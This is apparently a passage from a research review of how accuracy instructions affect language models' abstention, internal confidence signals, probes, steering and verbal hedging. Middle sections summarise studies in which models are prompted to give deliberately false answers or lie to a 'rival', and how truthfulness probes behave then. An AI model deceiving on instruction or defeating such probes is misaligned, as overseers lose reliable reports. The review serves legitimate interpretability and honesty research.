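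Zong and colleagues' experiments suggest one way to reconcile this with Kalai and colleagues' result. GPT-5 mini's behavior did not change when the penalty was increased a hundredfold, but it did change when abstaining was rewarded, and Kalai and colleagues stated their rules as rewards. But Kalai and colleagues also report similar results from a small trial with penalties. The models and questions differed between the studies too, so the form of the rule is at best part of the explanation.

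Exact wording can matter a lot even when the threshold is explicit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to abstain below a given level of confidence. The prompt worked on GPT-4o but barely affected Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions when the threshold was 100 percent. The researchers used the paraphrase with the strongest effect in the main experiment, so their later results for Gemma may overstate the effect of a typical instruction. Because the effect depends so much on wording, a null result from a single prompt is also weak evidence.

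Models can still abstain selectively when the prompt's wording changes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared a standard prompt with a more neutral one. How often and how selectively the models abstained varied with the wording, but in all sixteen combinations tested, they abstained more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right.

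### Bare requests and specific instructions

All these prompts give the model a way to decline, and many also state the penalty for an error. People often write something much simpler, such as "do not hallucinate". None of these experiments tests such a request by itself, so they can't show whether it works.

The closest evidence comes from Zong and colleagues, who tested the five I-CALM principles one at a time. The rest of the prompt still stated the points, asked for a confidence level and allowed "I don't know". Adding only "Always tell the truth" reduced GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it chose to answer from 42 to 38 percent. Its accuracy with forced guesses included stayed at about 44 percent.

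The instruction "Do not make assumptions without evidence" cut the share of wrong answers slightly more, to 37 percent, but it also made the model's best guesses worse. Forced accuracy fell from 44.5 to 38.6 percent. The model may have taken the instruction as a reason not to guess properly even when it had to.

These results measure the effect of a general request for accuracy on a model that already has permission to abstain. Without that permission, the request would probably have less effect, at least on factual questions that a model can't answer by reasoning.

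*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing urging on its own, because the models could always decline. Every question was multiple choice, and one of the five options was "I Don't Know/None of the above". For half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made this option correct. They then compared a plain prompt with two others. One encouraged the model to abstain when unsure and warned about the consequences of errors, and the other gave a more severe version of the same warning. They call this approach strict prompting.

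One part of the test had 900 questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of South India. The table gives results for the strongest and weakest of the models shown. The abstention rates for questions with a right answer are calculated from the other published figures.

| | Plain prompt | Warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo: abstained when no answer was right | 33% | 51% | 62% |
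| GPT-4 Turbo: abstained when an answer was right | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo: accuracy of answers given | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B: abstained when no answer was right | 4% | 36% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B: abstained when an answer was right | 1% | 26% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B: accuracy of answers given | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The warnings made both models abstain much more. GPT-4 Turbo's answers became somewhat more accurate because it used a stricter threshold for answering, but it didn't get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its *d′* for that distinction was 0.97 with both the plain prompt and the warning, and 0.81 with the severe warning.

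Mistral 7B gained nothing, apparently because it knew almost nothing about Carnatic music and so had no good answers to separate from the bad ones. Of the questions that had a right answer, it got 26 percent correct with the plain prompt, about what it would get by picking at random among the four real options. All six models in the study gave fewer right answers on these questions under either warning than under the plain prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly responded to the warnings, and abstained on only 4 percent of the questions even with the severe one.

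Instructions work better when a model can find the problem by reading the prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on questions that included some they couldn't answer and some with conflicting evidence. With no instruction, the models hallucinated on 30 to 50 percent of the questions. An instruction to abstain reduced this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the two stronger models also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

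Slobodkin and colleagues had found much the same when a passage lacked the answer to a question, and a hint greatly improved the replies. In both cases the evidence is in front of the model. A gap in its memory is harder for it to detect, and GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers on PopQA when given the "I don't know" instruction.

A more detailed instruction can list the problems to look for. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion or concern events after a model's training. With no special instruction, GPT-4o declined to give a definite answer to 69 percent of these questions on average, compared with 46 percent for DeepSeek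 R1 Distill Llama 70B, a reasoning model.

The researchers then wrote a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. It told the models to say "I don't know" if there wasn't enough evidence, and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should, without abstaining much more on questions they should have answered.

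Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a prompt can fix what they consider an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but their experiment doesn't settle the question. Their prompt described nearly the same kinds of flawed question that the benchmark contains, so it gave the models a list of what to distrust, much as Gallo and colleagues' specific warning did for people. That warning worked better than a general request for accuracy, and specific warnings may work better for models too. But Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test a general request, so the improvement could also have come from the permission to say "I don't know".

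## Whether an instruction reaches the internal signal

Accuracy instructions change how often models decline to answer. An instruction could do this by lowering a model's confidence, by making its confidence a better guide to which answers are right, or by raising the confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to separate these possibilities and concludes that instructions mainly act on the threshold.

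The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones, and used 1,000 of them in the main experiments. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's open model Qwen 80B first answered without the option to abstain, and later with it. The prompts asked for a single number and no explanation, so the results don't cover models that reason through a question before answering.

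### Confidence before and after a cautious prompt

In Phase 1, each model chose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. The models were overconfident, so the researchers rescaled these probabilities to match the models' accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

Phase 2 added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It advised the model to abstain unless it saw a clearly correct answer, because "It's better to be safe than sorry."

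| | Accuracy, Phase 1 | Abstained, Phase 2 | Accuracy of answers given, Phase 2 | AUROC, calibration questions | AUROC, main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.81 | 0.63 |

(The paper prints 73.1 percent for Qwen's accuracy in Phase 2 and 60.5 percent for Gemma's, but its own counts imply the figures in the table.)

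GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose by only 5.4 percentage points. If its best answer to each question stayed the same, about 60 percent of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69 percent of those it gave. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 9 points, but it declined four questions in five.

Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.90 reported for GPT-4o's confidence. If confidence in right and wrong answers formed two overlapping bell curves, a model with that AUROC could keep its most confident 43 percent of answers, the share that GPT-4o gave, and get about 94 percent of them right. But the 0.90 comes from the calibration questions. On the main questions, the AUROC is 0.746, according to a supplementary table, and the other models' figures drop by similar amounts. The paper doesn't explain why, and two sets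 of 1,000 questions from the same dataset shouldn't differ so much. Perhaps the higher figures cover all four options of each question instead of only the chosen one. That would be an easier test, because a model would get credit for giving obviously wrong options a low probability.

Even with an AUROC of 0.746, keeping the most confident 43 percent of answers would give about 82 percent accuracy. GPT-4o therefore screened its answers less well than it could have by using its Phase 1 confidence.

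That confidence was still the best predictor of abstention that Kumaran and colleagues tested. Its effect was about ten times as large as the effects of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the amount of relevant material on Wikipedia. But it left most of GPT-4o's decisions unexplained. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, confidence alone scored 0.11, and adding the other measures raised the score only to 0.14. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77 percent confidence, although their coefficients for confidence alone imply 56 percent.

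Some of what guided the models' decisions to abstain had little to do with whether their answers were correct. After Phase 1, the researchers asked each model, in a separate request, how confident it was in its answer. This verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even alongside the probabilities, but its AUROC for correctness was only 0.53 to 0.60. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted correctness no better, with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the probe's output to the probabilities and verbal confidence did not improve predictions of abstention. Other information in the same activations did, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

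### Steering the decision

In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma toward or away from answering. They collected its activations on 50 questions that it had answered correctly under the cautious prompt. On 25 of them, it had given its answer a much higher probability than the abstain option (0.64 versus 0.12 on average). On the other 25, the two probabilities were almost equal (0.29 and 0.27). The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector, which they added or subtracted while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

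Without steering, abstention was about 28 percent. The strongest push away from answering raised it to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push toward answering lowered it to 7.0 percent. These pushes were at most 6 percent of the size of the activations, far smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues needed to make Gemma 2 refuse.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how the steering worked. It could have moved probability from the abstain option to the real answers, which they call confidence redistribution. Or it could have changed the policy, meaning how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to confidence and 26 percent to policy, and conclude that confidence drives abstention. (In this kind of analysis, the shares don't add up exactly.)

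The 67 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the top real answer. The researchers measured confidence redistribution as the change in the gap between these two probabilities, so it was almost bound to account for much of the change in abstention. They also deliberately built the steering vector from questions that differed in this gap, because they wanted the vector to come from the setting in which they would use it. The vector may therefore represent a willingness to answer as much as a judgement that the answer is right.

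Steering seems to have mostly moved the threshold, because accuracy on the questions answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent as coverage rose from 33.5 to 93 percent. About half of the extra answers were therefore right. The cautious prompt had also made Gemma decline many questions for a small gain in accuracy.

Steering seems to have less effect on confident errors, which most need it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), steering changed abstention more on uncertain errors than on confident ones, for every model and at every strength. A stricter confidence threshold would produce the same pattern, because it filters out the least confident answers first and leaves confident mistakes in place.

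An instruction can have an even less selective effect. *Dr. No* (2026) develops a steering method for models that take images as well as text, and compares it with a prompt that asks the model to abstain when necessary, a kind of prompt it calls "a coarse global control". On one set of questions about images, the prompt made the models much better at declining unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. On another set, the prompt improved the overall score, apparently because the models became more cautious about everything.

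### Following a stated threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, the chance that their answer was correct, and to answer only if that estimate was above a stated threshold. Otherwise they had to choose option 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The threshold varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so only after the researchers reworded the prompt. The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of the questions in Phase 2. The results therefore describe models that respond to this kind of prompt, and can't show how common such models are.

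To find the rule each model was in effect following, the researchers fitted a curve to its decisions. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was approximately

*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with confidence in percent, as measured in Phase 1. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have *T* equal to its confidence. At 80 percent confidence, GPT-4o's *T* was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46 percent. At 54 percent confidence it was zero, so below that level GPT-4o would usually abstain even when the prompt set no minimum at all.

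The other models were also too cautious at 80 percent confidence. Gemma was as likely to answer as to abstain at a stated threshold of about 54 percent, Qwen at 67 percent and DeepSeek at 76 percent.

GPT-4o's decisions also changed gradually as the threshold rose. When its confidence was 80 percent, the fitted curve implies that it abstained 18 percent of the time at a threshold of 0, 75 percent at 80, and 85 percent at 100. Under the stated rule, it should never have abstained at thresholds below 80 and always abstained at thresholds above 80. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one point. The instruction clearly affected GPT-4o, but the number in it worked more like a request for some caution than like a cutoff.

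A more direct request to act on confidence can have almost no effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* added a sentence telling models to avoid the penalty by using their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. Their stated confidence and abstention rates barely changed.

### Did the instruction leave confidence unchanged?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold instruction changed how the models used their confidence but left the confidence itself fundamentally unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold in Phase 4.

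But Phase 1 confidence was measured only once, before the models saw a threshold, so the recorded figure would be the same even if a demanding threshold also made GPT-4o less confident. Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment had the same limitation.

The researchers also measured GPT-4o's confidence during Phase 4, which did change with the threshold. They correlated abstention with the threshold and with confidence across a grid of the two. With Phase 1 confidence, the correlations were 0.63 for the threshold and −0.69 for confidence. With Phase 4 confidence, they were 0.11 and −0.91, so the threshold added little information about abstention beyond the model's current confidence.

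They take this to mean that Phase 4 confidence reflects a decision the model had already made. That is plausible, because the probabilities of the five options sum to 1, so a more probable abstain option leaves less for the real answers. But the same pattern would appear if the instruction had lowered the model's confidence before the decision.

Another of their analyses avoids the problem of the shared total, and it suggests that the prompt did affect how the models judged the answers. The researchers removed the abstain option from the Phase 2 probabilities, rescaled the other four to add up to 1, and compared them with the Phase 1 probabilities. In all four models, the probabilities had changed more on questions where the model abstained. DeepSeek's most probable option from Phase 1 remained the most probable 92 percent of the time when it answered, compared with 67 percent when it abstained.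 For GPT-4o, the most probable option changed on 18 percent of all questions. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the models substantially recompute their probabilities when they can abstain.

These changes don't show whether the models' judgement improved, because probabilities can shift without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. GPT-4o's modest accuracy in Phase 2 gives little reason to think that separation improved.

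Offering a way to abstain can also change a model's output, whatever the option is called. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests on true-or-false questions with a third option, "Unknown". When the researchers renamed that option "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate at which models chose it changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. The probability of "Unknown" rose in the models' later layers, which the researchers interpret as a late override of the answer.

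If so, the models might already have worked out an answer when they abstained. The researchers looked for one in the models' written reasoning, but 41 percent of it pointed to the right answer, 37 percent to the wrong one and the rest to neither, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest probing the middle layers for the right answer next.

### Truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts

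Researchers can also compare a model's activations under different instructions. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", to label true or false. One prompt told the model that it was honest and must always be truthful. A neutral prompt left this out, and a deceptive prompt told the model to assess the statement incorrectly.

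The truthful prompt had little effect on most models' answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a varied set of claims was 76.3 percent with the neutral prompt and 77.0 percent with the truthful one. On another set of facts, five of the seven models did slightly worse when told to be truthful. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, did worse on all seven groups of statements. The deceptive prompt had a much larger effect, reducing the Llama model's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97 to 10 percent.

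Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the Llama model and Gemma 2 9B. They averaged each feature over a set of statements and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the Llama model, the averages under the truthful and neutral prompts had a similarity above 0.95 in every layer, while the deceptive prompt shifted them substantially in the early and middle layers. The models probably already treat such questions as requests for the truth, so an instruction to be truthful changes little.

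However, a similarity above 0.95 doesn't rule out an important change. Kumaran and colleagues' pushes changed how often Gemma abstained by tens of percentage points, yet the similarity between its activations before and after even the strongest push would still have been 0.998 if that push was at right angles to them. An average over many statements could also hide opposite changes on statements the model knows and ones it doesn't.

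Long and colleagues' probes don't measure a knowledge-boundary signal either. They accurately predicted whether the model would output "True" or "False" under all three prompts. A model that has never learned which country a city is in still has to output one of the two, and a probe could predict that output without detecting any uncertainty.

The researchers also trained a separate probe for each prompt, which can be misleading, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. A Llama model received a secret value of 0 or 1, with instructions to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the ally trials, the true value and the expected answer were always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. In the rival trials, they were opposites. On one version of the prompt, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 in the rival trials, as if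 the model had reversed its internal record of the true value. A probe trained on a different version and then left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same trials.

A fixed probe can become unreliable when the prompt changes. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of true and false statement did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, but a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each. Researchers comparing a neutral prompt with an accuracy instruction would therefore do best to train one probe on examples of both and keep it fixed.

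### Changing an internal state on request

An accuracy instruction could help if models can adjust their own internal states when asked. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a simple form of this ability in Anthropic's Claude models. He asked them to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched a vector for that word.

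The match was closer when the prompt told the models to think about the word than when it told them not to, but in both cases it was above the level for unrelated words. Every model Lindsey tested showed this difference. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In the most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the match disappeared by the last layer, so the word was represented internally without affecting the sentence.

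*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found something similar in a model that processes images. While the model wrote a fixed sentence about a photo, telling it to imagine an object produced stronger activations for that object than telling it not to think about the object. In the later layers, this held for at least 95 percent of objects. The instruction had no consistent effect on the activations for an unrelated object.

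These experiments show that an instruction can change a specific internal state, but the prompt always named the word or object. Lindsey suggests that the model may carry the word forward from the prompt, and do so more strongly when the prompt marks it as important. A request for accuracy can't improve the knowledge-boundary signal in this way. The model would have to strengthen the signal for questions it can answer and weaken it for those it can't, which would require it to already tell them apart. If an instruction made the features for unfamiliar names more active on every question, the model would decline more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline.

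In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) reported that models can learn to control their activations from feedback. They showed models sentences labeled by a probe, then asked for a new sentence that would earn a particular label. The activations moved in the requested direction.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object that the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations. If the labelled examples are all about kindness, a model can write another kind sentence, and the words will produce the matching activations. To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues had each model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, they gave it a score from a probe on its activations and asked it to raise that score, without explaining what it measured.

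Four Llama and Qwen models showed no reliable control over the probe's output. It rose over the session when the researchers rewarded positive sentiment, but also when they rewarded negative sentiment or gave random scores. A few effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and types of probe. One type distinguished true statements from false ones. The probes were right only 73 percent of the time, so the scores were noisy. The task was also harder than Lindsey's, because the models had to discover what to change.

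None of this work tested confidence. Ji-An and colleagues list confidence judgements among the topics for future research.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether an accuracy instruction changes how well the same internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Slobodkin and colleagues came close by telling models that a question might be unanswerable, but their models had to read a passage rather than recall facts.

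A direct test would have the model answer several thousand factual questions under two prompts that differ only in the accuracy instruction. Researchers would grade the answers under each prompt separately, because the instruction can change an answer. They would then train one probe on some of the questions under both prompts and, without retraining it, compare its AUROC under each prompt on the remaining questions. They should also repeat the comparison on only the questions where the answer stayed the same. Otherwise, the AUROC could change just because the model had replaced some of its answers.

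If the probe's scores all fell but its AUROC stayed the same, the instruction would have made the model less confident without improving its judgement. A higher AUROC would mean that the signal had become more informative, and would be the best evidence yet that asking a model for accuracy can improve monitoring.

The researchers would then run both prompts again with an option to abstain. An instruction might leave the signal unchanged but make the model act on it more consistently. The AUROC would then stay the same, but the model would get better at choosing which questions to decline, which Higham's *d′* would detect. This improvement in control would not be detectable from the forced answers alone.

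The test would need many questions. Even with 1,000, a single AUROC of around 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction, so a small improvement could easily go unnoticed. Using the same questions under both prompts would make it easier to detect.

Kumaran and colleagues could already run a rough version of this test with the probabilities they recorded. They have GPT-4o's probabilities for the same 1,000 questions with and without the cautious prompt, and have already rescaled the cautious ones to exclude the abstain option. They could calculate the AUROC of those rescaled probabilities and compare it with the 0.746 from Phase 1. Any difference could come from either the warning or the abstain option, since Phase 2 introduced both at once.

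## Confidence that models state in words

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even without access to its activations or token probabilities. Asking a model to be careful may lead it to add "probably" to its answers, but this helps only if it adds the word to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number, usually a percentage. Researchers can also offer categories. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. Some prompts explain the scale, as in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where 95 to 100 means "Absolutely certain". A model can also hedge in the answer itself, for example with "I think".

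How well a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on when it gives them. Researchers can ask for a rating before the model answers, in the same reply, or in a second pass that shows the model its own answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on maths problems, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings rose from 0.50, which is chance, before answering to 0.79 afterwards. The gains for factual recall were modest, probably because recalling a name produces much less new evidence about whether the answer is right than working through a problem does. People's predictions about their own memory also improve once they have tried to retrieve the answer.

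Asking a model in a second pass whether its answer is true doesn't always help. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.81, but when the researchers instead used the probability of "True" in a second pass as the confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.51. The same method had improved the results for other models.

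### Ten answers, scored three ways

Researchers usually score stated confidence in three ways. To calculate calibration error, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC measures only whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones.

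Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It states 100 percent confidence in five answers, four of them right, and 80 percent in the other five, three of them right. One new prompt lowers every rating by 20 points. Another leaves the model just as overconfident but swaps the ratings of two answers, so that the wrong answer rated 100 percent drops to 80 and a right one rises from 80 to 100.

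| | Original | Every rating 20 points lower | Two ratings exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more confident answers | 4 right, rated 100% | 4 right, rated 80% | 5 right, rated 100% |
| Five less confident answers | 3 right, rated 80% | 3 right, rated 60% | 2 right, rated 80% |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first prompt makes calibration perfect, but someone who keeps the five most confident answers gets the same five as before, including the wrong one. But someone who accepts every answer rated above 70 percent now accepts five answers instead of ten, and her accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent. She could have gotten the same result from the original ratings by raising her cutoff to 90 percent.

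The second prompt doesn't improve calibration, but it removes every error from the top five. The Brier score improves by the same amount with both prompts, so it doesn't distinguish between these effects. Showing that a prompt that "improves confidence" also improves monitoring therefore requires an AUROC or a comparison of accuracy at equal coverage.

Zong and colleagues compared their I-CALM prompt on GPT-5 mini with a rule that keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence. I-CALM had a lower calibration error (0.10 versus 0.17) and a lower Brier score (0.19 versus 0.22). But at the same coverage, 36 percent of answers under I-CALM were wrong, compared with 32 percent under the rule.

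*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that its prompts reduced calibration error and spread the confidence ratings more widely in every model it tested. Neither result shows that the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since a model can use more of the scale without giving its wrong answers lower ratings.

### From the first experiments to current models

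Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, credit Lin, Hilton and Evans with introducing the method of having models state their confidence in words. In 2022, they trained a model to do this for its answers to maths questions. In 2023, Tian and others found that the stated confidence of chat-trained models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, and that calibration improved when the model had to consider several possible answers first. Xiong and others, in a paper first posted the same year, compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that the models remained overconfident, though combining the ratings from several replies helped.

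*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, probes separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the stated confidence is close to chance.

Larger models vary a lot. The table shows some results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026). The last column, calculated from each model's overall accuracy, is the Brier score the model would get if its confidence in every answer equalled that accuracy.

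| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 score much better than they would by stating the same confidence for every answer, so their ratings must carry information about which answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores almost exactly what it would get by stating 90 percent every time. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

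Good calibration and good resolution often don't occur together. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error stayed between 0.03 and 0.08 on three of the task sets, but its AUROC, which measures resolution, ranged from 0.85 down to 0.67. On one set, Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration error was twice Claude's (0.16 compared with 0.08), but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.67. Some of the paper's tables don't highlight the lowest calibration errors, because methods that make all the scores nearly the same can bring the error close to zero.

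### Being right and being faithful

Stated confidence can be judged against the model's own uncertainty as well as against the truth, the standard used so far. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital every time it was asked, without hedging, would be wrong, but its tone would be faithful to its own uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3's "15 June" was unfaithful because the model gave a different date each time but stated each one flatly, and it would have been just as unfaithful if one of the dates had been right.

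In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to measure this. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, applied it to 16 models and ten datasets. They used a second model to split each reply into separate claims and to rate how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's actual confidence in a claim, they sampled 20 more replies to the same question and measured how many agreed with it. A reply with *N* claims then scores

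faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

When asked who produced the film *Yuva*, GPT-4o mini named A.R. Rahman without hedging. The decisiveness was 1.0 and the confidence 0.4, so the reply scores 0.4. When asked who wrote the film *Partner*, the model replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", with a decisiveness of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.1. This reply scores 0.85, although it is also wrong.

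The measure can misjudge a model that keeps saying it doesn't know. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o mini replied that the author was uncertain. Its other 20 replies said much the same, so the method assigned a confidence of 1.0 and counted the hedging as unfaithful.

The researchers score each dataset by averaging faithfulness across ten confidence levels, weighted equally. When they weren't asked to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, because they usually sounded decisive even when their answers varied. Simple requests to hedge raised the scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording made little difference. Better factual calibration didn't guarantee better faithfulness. One prompting method designed to improve factual calibration lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

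### What metacognitive prompts change

Liu and colleagues then developed MetaFaith, which generates prompts that describe the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", a precise sense of its own confidence. The most successful version also lists hedges with matching probabilities, such as "highly likely" for 0.87 and "unlikely" for 0.21. It raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and accuracy stayed about the same as with a simple request to hedge.

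The researchers also tested the list of hedges without the description. The table shows the results on PopQA. The ranges come from prompts written by two different models.

| | Simple request to hedge | List of hedges only | List and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
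| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list alone accounts for between half and just over three quarters of the improvement. Liu and colleagues emphasize the rest and call the metacognitive description crucial. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model hedges the right answers, though. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and the average confidence across the levels is 0.5. A model that hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, and no average in the table is higher than that.

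This doesn't prove that the models hedged everything equally. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help settle that. Liu and colleagues calculated it for the simple prompts, where it was weak for most models, but not for MetaFaith, which they scored only on faithfulness and accuracy. Three graduate students preferred the MetaFaith replies in 83 percent of comparisons, but they saw only three replies from each prompt, which gave them little evidence of how uncertain the model was.

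In a later and better test, Liu and Cohan (2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*) studied 13 models without assuming that a model uses "perhaps" the way people do. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again using agreement between sampled replies. A model that used these phrases differently from people, but consistently, would do well on this test.

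The models did only moderately well. Their confidence differed little from one phrase to another, and the same phrase could reflect a different level of confidence on another dataset. The phrases' ranking by confidence was fairly stable across datasets, but mostly because sentences with no hedge ranked near the top. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. So readers can learn more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they choose.

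Liu and Cohan then gave four of the models a metacognitive prompt. The relative spread of confidence between phrases fell in all four, for example from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The spread should have grown if the prompt had made the models better at matching words to their uncertainty, so most of MetaFaith's gain looks like a change in wording. A less decisive tone is still an improvement for a model that used to sound certain of everything, but it doesn't help a reader pick out the doubtful answers.

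### Where a stated rating comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

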